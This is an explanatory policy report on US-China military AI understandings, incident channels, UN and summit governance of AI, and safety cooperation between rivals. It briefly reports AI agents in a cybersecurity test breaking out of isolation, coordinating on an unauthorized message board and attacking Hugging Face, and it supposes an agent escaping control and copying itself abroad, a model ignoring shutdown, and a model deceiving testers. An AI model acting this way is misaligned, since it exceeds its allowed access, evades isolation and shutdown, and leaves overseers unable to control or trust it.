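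China and the United States put more in writing after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Both said they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due in November. The Americans called AI "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred term. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

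Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three ways he described the agreement. The table compares these with what the two governments wrote after the September visit, taken from Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

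| | Wording | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| **Bessent, first version** | Humans "always" involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | A drone that picks its own target after losing its radio link |
| **Bessent, second version** | AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | A large attack that AI runs alone, though "major" has no definition |
| **Bessent, third version** | No "major military operation" launched "without a human being involved" | An operation that AI starts by itself |
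| **China, in writing (September)** | AI "must be kept under human control" | Unclear, since it covers AI in general |
| **United States, in writing (September)** | A dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Nothing |

The first version would be a major change, because American policy allows weapons that choose targets without a person's approval. The third is probably closer to what Washington meant, since Hegseth had announced a command for autonomous warfare seven weeks earlier. That version would change very little, because people already start major operations, and after that the weapons could choose all the targets.

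"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who approved the Minab strike would have been involved in it.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It may be too early to expect an explanation, since leaders often agree on a principle and leave the wording to officials, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. For now, other governments have little to go on beyond a television interview.

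### Confidence-building measures

The AI dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, which Lonergan defines as voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. These measures do not limit weapons, and the American and Chinese plans include no means of verification or enforcement.

Suppose an American surveillance drone loses its radio link near Taiwan, and a software fault turns it towards a Chinese naval base. The local commander sees an aircraft approaching and has a few minutes to decide whether an attack has begun. If American officers quickly report the fault, the drone's course and that it is unarmed, the commander can check the message against the radar. A single drone, with no other American forces on the move, fits the explanation. The commander may still shoot it down,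 but is less likely to fire at anything else.

A message like this could also be a lie, sent to make the other side hesitate at the start of a real attack. Its value therefore depends on whether the other side can check it and whether earlier messages were true.

Military contacts also depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Beijing has sometimes refused military contacts to show displeasure, which makes them least reliable in a crisis. The September statements do little to prevent such refusals. The Chinese list does not define an AI incident, set a time limit for reporting one or name the offices responsible, and the American wording that Lonergan quotes is no more specific.

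These gaps can be filled, and notification does not have to remain voluntary. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union made a legally binding agreement to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

### A step towards law or a substitute for it

Supporters of voluntary measures think governments can build habits now and write them into law later. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, describe how states can codify a shared expectation as a legal rule. They think a norm spreads more easily if states find it acceptable and can verify and enforce it. Secrecy makes military AI hard to verify, but they do not consider verification hopeless. Britain and Norway, for example, have practised verifying the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon.

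In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn argue on more practical grounds that armies are adopting AI now and want to learn how to use it safely, while talks on binding rules move slowly and may fall behind the technology. They want middle powers to continue REAIM whether or not the United States and China take part. The summits could also take over some of the training planned under the American Political Declaration, whose work stopped in 2025, according to Just Security. Horowitz helped to build this approach at the Pentagon, which gives him a stake in defending it but also a better sense than most of what an army might accept.

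REAIM gives this view some support. The summit began outside the UN but led to a General Assembly resolution within two years, and then to a UN meeting open to all states. An article in Just Security suggested that this meeting could help prepare for a formal working group. Although governments now meet regularly, there is little evidence so far that they have become more restrained.

Critics fear that governments will declare support for a norm to improve their reputations without changing their behaviour, a risk that Sweijs and Romansky acknowledge and call "norm signalling". Governments can also use voluntary promises to argue against law. In the American speech of November 2025, the delegate cited the Pentagon's voluntary principles as evidence that the United States already led the world, while opposing a resolution that would only have arranged more talks.

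Voluntary talks may also take diplomats' time away from a treaty. According to Just Security, states probably would not run separate formal General Assembly processes on autonomous weapons and on military AI in general. If they chose the broader subject because it was easier, the treaty would be delayed.

The criticism applies more to the summit pledges than to the incident channel. No one was offering a treaty on AI incidents that the channel could displace, and a timely warning about a stray drone is useful even if no law follows. The pledges are more ambitious but easier to abandon. The United States endorsed two REAIM documents and then declined the third, apparently without consequence. If endorsing them had become a habit, a new administration should have found it harder to break.

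Governments could make the pledges more useful by publishing what they have done to carry them out. Each could, for example, publish its legal review procedure every year, with the number of systems reviewed and the number changed. Other countries could then see whether a pledge had changed anything, and negotiators would have a tested procedure to copy into a treaty.

### Talks without the EU

Neither the EU nor Russia has a seat in the talks between Washington and Beijing. Since Russia is left out despite its large nuclear arsenal, the EU's absence is not simply a sign of weakness. The EU's absence also makes little difference to the incident channel, because a European official could not tell Beijing why an American drone had changed course.

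European governments have more influence over the summit documents. The Netherlands started REAIM, Spain hosted the latest summit in A Coruña, and 22 of the 45 states that endorsed the A Coruña document are EU members. The five EU members that did not endorse it are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and may be equally wary of new limits. But Finland also decided to leave that treaty and still endorsed the A Coruña document, so fear of Russia cannot be the whole explanation.

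States without nuclear weapons also help make these norms. Biden and Xi agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, and about a year later Mexico, which has none, used it in a UN resolution urging other countries to make similar declarations. The resolution brought the norm, which already had credibility from the two presidents' agreement, before all 193 UN members. An EU member could propose a similar resolution based on the Shenzhen understanding if Trump and Xi spell out what it means.

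The risk for Europeans is that the two presidents set a very low standard. If the United States and China decide that human involvement means only that a person starts the operation, other armies could cite that definition to reject anything stricter. The EU's requirement of human control for defence funding would then look like an exception rather than a model.

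## How does the rivalry affect cooperation on wider AI risk?

Some of the AI incidents that Washington and Beijing might report to each other through their planned channel would not be military. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

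Wider AI risk affects both civilians and armies, and includes accidents, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that the risk spans several fields, because the same general-purpose models are coming into use in biological research, cyber operations and military decision-making. Yet the main international frameworks either exclude military uses or do not mention them.

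### Who takes part in what

| | United States | China | Russia | EU | Military and security uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New Delhi summit declaration** | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | No mention of military uses |
| **Network of AI safety institutes** | Member | Not a member | Not a member | Member | No mention in its 2025 relaunch |
| **UN scientific panel** | Two experts, but voted against the appointments | Two experts | One expert | Ten experts from member states | Military uses excluded |
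| **Council of Europe convention** | Signed, not ratified | Not signed | Not signed | Ratified | Defence excluded; national security exemption allowed |

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and the EU signed its declaration, but Russia did not take part. In Seoul the next year, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, but China did not. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement while the United States and Britain refused.

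All four powers endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, according to the list published by the AI Impact Summit (2026). New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, later counted 91 endorsements from countries and international organisations. The declaration was easy to join because it deals mostly with access to AI, skills and economic growth, and its main safety measure is a voluntary collection of testing tools and good practices. Fortune (2026) described the summit week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

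The safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Their network presented the results of a joint testing exercise at its first meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2024, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists nine countries and the EU as members. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". China is not a member, which probably matters more than the new name because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest models that anyone can download.

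In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Its experts serve in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than two. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that the world lacks reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI.

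The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in written submissions beforehand, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This split had little to do with the great powers. Many governments apparently worry more about being left behind than about losing control of AI. A second session is due in New York in May 2027.

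The Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but this does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member state. By late October, none of the other 20 signatories had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

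### Leaving armies out

The UN negotiations of 2025 are the best-documented case of governments removing military AI from an agreement. An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the 2024 agreement that had promised the expert panel and the Dialogue. The next draft limited the resolution itself to the non-military domain, adding that it "does not touch" military AI. By 17 July, another draft had extended the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue would do. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), kept that wording, so the experts cannot decide for themselves to study military AI.

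The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on the panel without a vote. Three months later the United States and Russia voted against a resolution on military AI, which suggests that excluding military AI from the panel's work made agreement easier. But the drafts give no reason for the exclusion, and rivalry may not be the only one. Governments also shield their armed forces and intelligence agencies from scrutiny by allies. European governments did so in the AI Act, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes defence even though neither China nor Russia has signed it.

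The panel's report lists terrorist use of AI to make biological weapons among the questions that need more evidence, yet it treats chemical and biological misuse as outside the panel's mandate where it concerns the military. The panel can therefore ask whether AI would help an amateur make a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army's laboratory, which would have far better equipment and staff.

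### Forums and rival forums

Leaving out military AI did not secure lasting American support. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against and 2 abstentions. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian expert's links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

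The American delegate said the UN should concentrate on its core missions, including international peace and security. Yet the United States had recently opposed UN talks on military AI, which seem to fall within that mission. Its objection makes more sense as a preference for forums it leads. On 25 and 26 June it hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its group for securing supplies of chips and other technology, where 34 other countries signed a statement favouring growth in AI. Less than two weeks later, it sent a White House adviser to the Geneva Dialogue to speak about AI adoption and economic growth.

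China also prefers a forum of its own. Nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, it hosted the signing of the agreement for its World AI Cooperation Organization. Europeans do something similar with the Council of Europe's convention, which they negotiated in an organisation where European states hold most of the seats. The EU plans to apply the convention to companies through its own AI Act, though the convention will be open to countries elsewhere once it enters into force.

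Pax Silica deals mainly with supply chains and China's organisation with AI skills, so neither duplicates the UN panel. The EU has joined Pax Silica while also supporting the UN's work. But some participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise feared that the two groups together would encourage governments to see AI governance as a choice between Washington and Beijing. The speakers were anonymous, and their remarks are better evidence of what specialists worry about than of what governments will do.

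Competition is producing more obvious duplication in testing. On 8 July, a day after the Dialogue ended, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative for organisations worldwide to pool their methods and equipment for evaluating AI models. The safety institutes' network already does much of this without China. If the two groups developed incompatible tests, a company in Kenya might have to pay for both before selling the same medical chatbot to American and Chinese customers.

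Countries outside the rivalry can limit the harm it does to cooperation. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China or compete with their groups, but argues that the UN can still help other countries agree on common terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible incident reports. At Geneva, Costa Rica proposed reaching a basic version of this by 2027, a modest aim that does not need US or Chinese approval.

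### Safety research that might help a rival

Governments can also have a reason to keep safety research from each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety methods also make AI more capable. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the answers the raters prefer. This can make the model less likely to give dangerous advice, but it also makes it more useful to whoever has it, including an army.

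There is no clear public case of a government withholding a finished AI safety method because it might help a rival, though such a decision would probably be secret. The closest evidence is an American executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a classified process for deciding which new models need special attention. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber defence agency lead this work, while NIST, whose AI centre tests models with other countries' institutes, has only a consultative role. The officials who work with foreign testers may therefore know less than those leading the classified work. But classification also protects company secrets and keeps hackers from learning about weaknesses, so the order does not prove that the government aimed to deny safety knowledge to China.

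In a more definite example from nuclear history, American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together in the 1990s on guarding and tracking nuclear material. The exchanges stopped after a US congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Better protection of Chinese nuclear material would have made Americans safer too, but fear of spying outweighed that benefit.

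### What rivals could do together

The reasons for cooperation are just as practical, because some AI disasters could harm both countries and give neither an advantage. A terrorist group that used AI to make a pathogen could start an epidemic in any country. An AI agent that escaped a company's control could copy itself to computers abroad, and the affected government would want to know quickly how to stop it.

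Bucknall and colleagues ask whether each of four kinds of joint technical work would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm.

| Joint work | Example | A danger in doing it with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors may learn how a data centre protects itself |
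| **Shared protocols** | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A government may shape the standard to favour its own companies |
| **Shared infrastructure** | Providing computing power for safety experiments | A partner may use it to build dangerous systems |
| **Joint evaluations** | Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | The test may reveal secrets about weapons or defences |

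The researchers consider verification methods and protocols the easier areas for cooperation. Verification usually confirms a claim the developer has already made, so it need not reveal a new way to improve a model. Protocols mostly write down what all sides already know. A shared definition of an AI incident would also be immediately useful, because the planned channel between Washington and Beijing does not yet have one.

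A partner who helped write verification software could hide a backdoor in it to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Public development would let both governments inspect the code before relying on it.

Their conclusion need not conflict with Vaynman and Volpe's view that inspecting military AI would expose too many secrets, because developing an inspection method is different from using it on a weapon. American and Chinese researchers could build a tool for measuring computing power and try it on a civilian data centre without either army agreeing to an inspection. The study also compares the risks of cooperation rather than its benefits. Joint work in an area could be safe for rivals and still do little to prevent an accident.

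Researchers cooperate more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States and China produce more joint research than any other pair of countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the main foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI in 2024.

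### How far the Cold War comparison goes

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. An unauthorised Soviet missile launch would have endangered the United States too. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and the results helped them agree on how to check limits on testing. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. They could use only approved sensors with limited resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft first. Inspectors checking an AI agreement could work under similar limits, for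 instance by counting the chips in a data centre without seeing what ran on them.

These examples show that rivals can cooperate on safety while they continue to arm, but AI differs from nuclear weapons. The United States had a working warhead lock to share, but no government has an equivalent for advanced AI. The UN panel found that reliable methods of control are still missing. A lock also leaves a warhead's power unchanged, whereas some AI safety methods make the model more capable. Governments owned all the warheads, while private companies build most advanced AI models and can refuse to disclose how they work. Limits on software are also much harder to check than limits on nuclear tests, which scientists can detect from far away.

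Cold War cooperation wasn't permanent. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021. Sharing designs for nuclear weapon locks was more durable, because a country that had received the designs could keep using them even if relations broke down. For AI, this is a reason to share a method that works without further contact, if researchers can find one.

### Is it worth leaving out military AI?

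Excluding military AI has benefits. Experts from the United States, China, Russia and nine EU countries broadly agreed on the findings of a single report, which would probably have been much harder if they had also had to assess Russian drones in Ukraine or American targeting software in Iran. Much of what they learn about civilian AI will also apply to armies. For example, if a model ignores a shutdown instruction in a company's laboratory, an army that plans to use the same model has reason to worry.

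As a result, no UN body has the job of connecting civilian and military AI risks. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* leaves out civilian AI, just as the panel's mandate leaves out military AI. Suppose a general-purpose model deceives its testers at a company, and an army uses the same model on a classified network to recommend targets. The panel may study the first case and diplomats at the military talks may discuss the second, but neither group has been asked to examine whether the same fault could affect both uses. Such overlap already exists, since Claude is used both in ordinary offices and with the Maven targeting system.

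Some existing rules apply to the largest AI risks. International humanitarian law covers attacks that use AI, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons however a state designs them. But the convention has no inspectors, and humanitarian law does not require an army to show outsiders how it tested a model. The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review and auditable records for high-risk uses such as military decision support. A government could adopt these measures alone, but its rivals would still have to trust the results.

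Excluding military AI was probably a reasonable concession to get the panel created, but it is a poor permanent arrangement. The General Assembly can reconsider the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue in the session that begins in September 2027. It could keep the panel's research civilian and ask the panel to brief diplomats at the military talks on faults in general-purpose models, without requiring any army to reveal secrets. Those diplomats can already use the panel's published findings.
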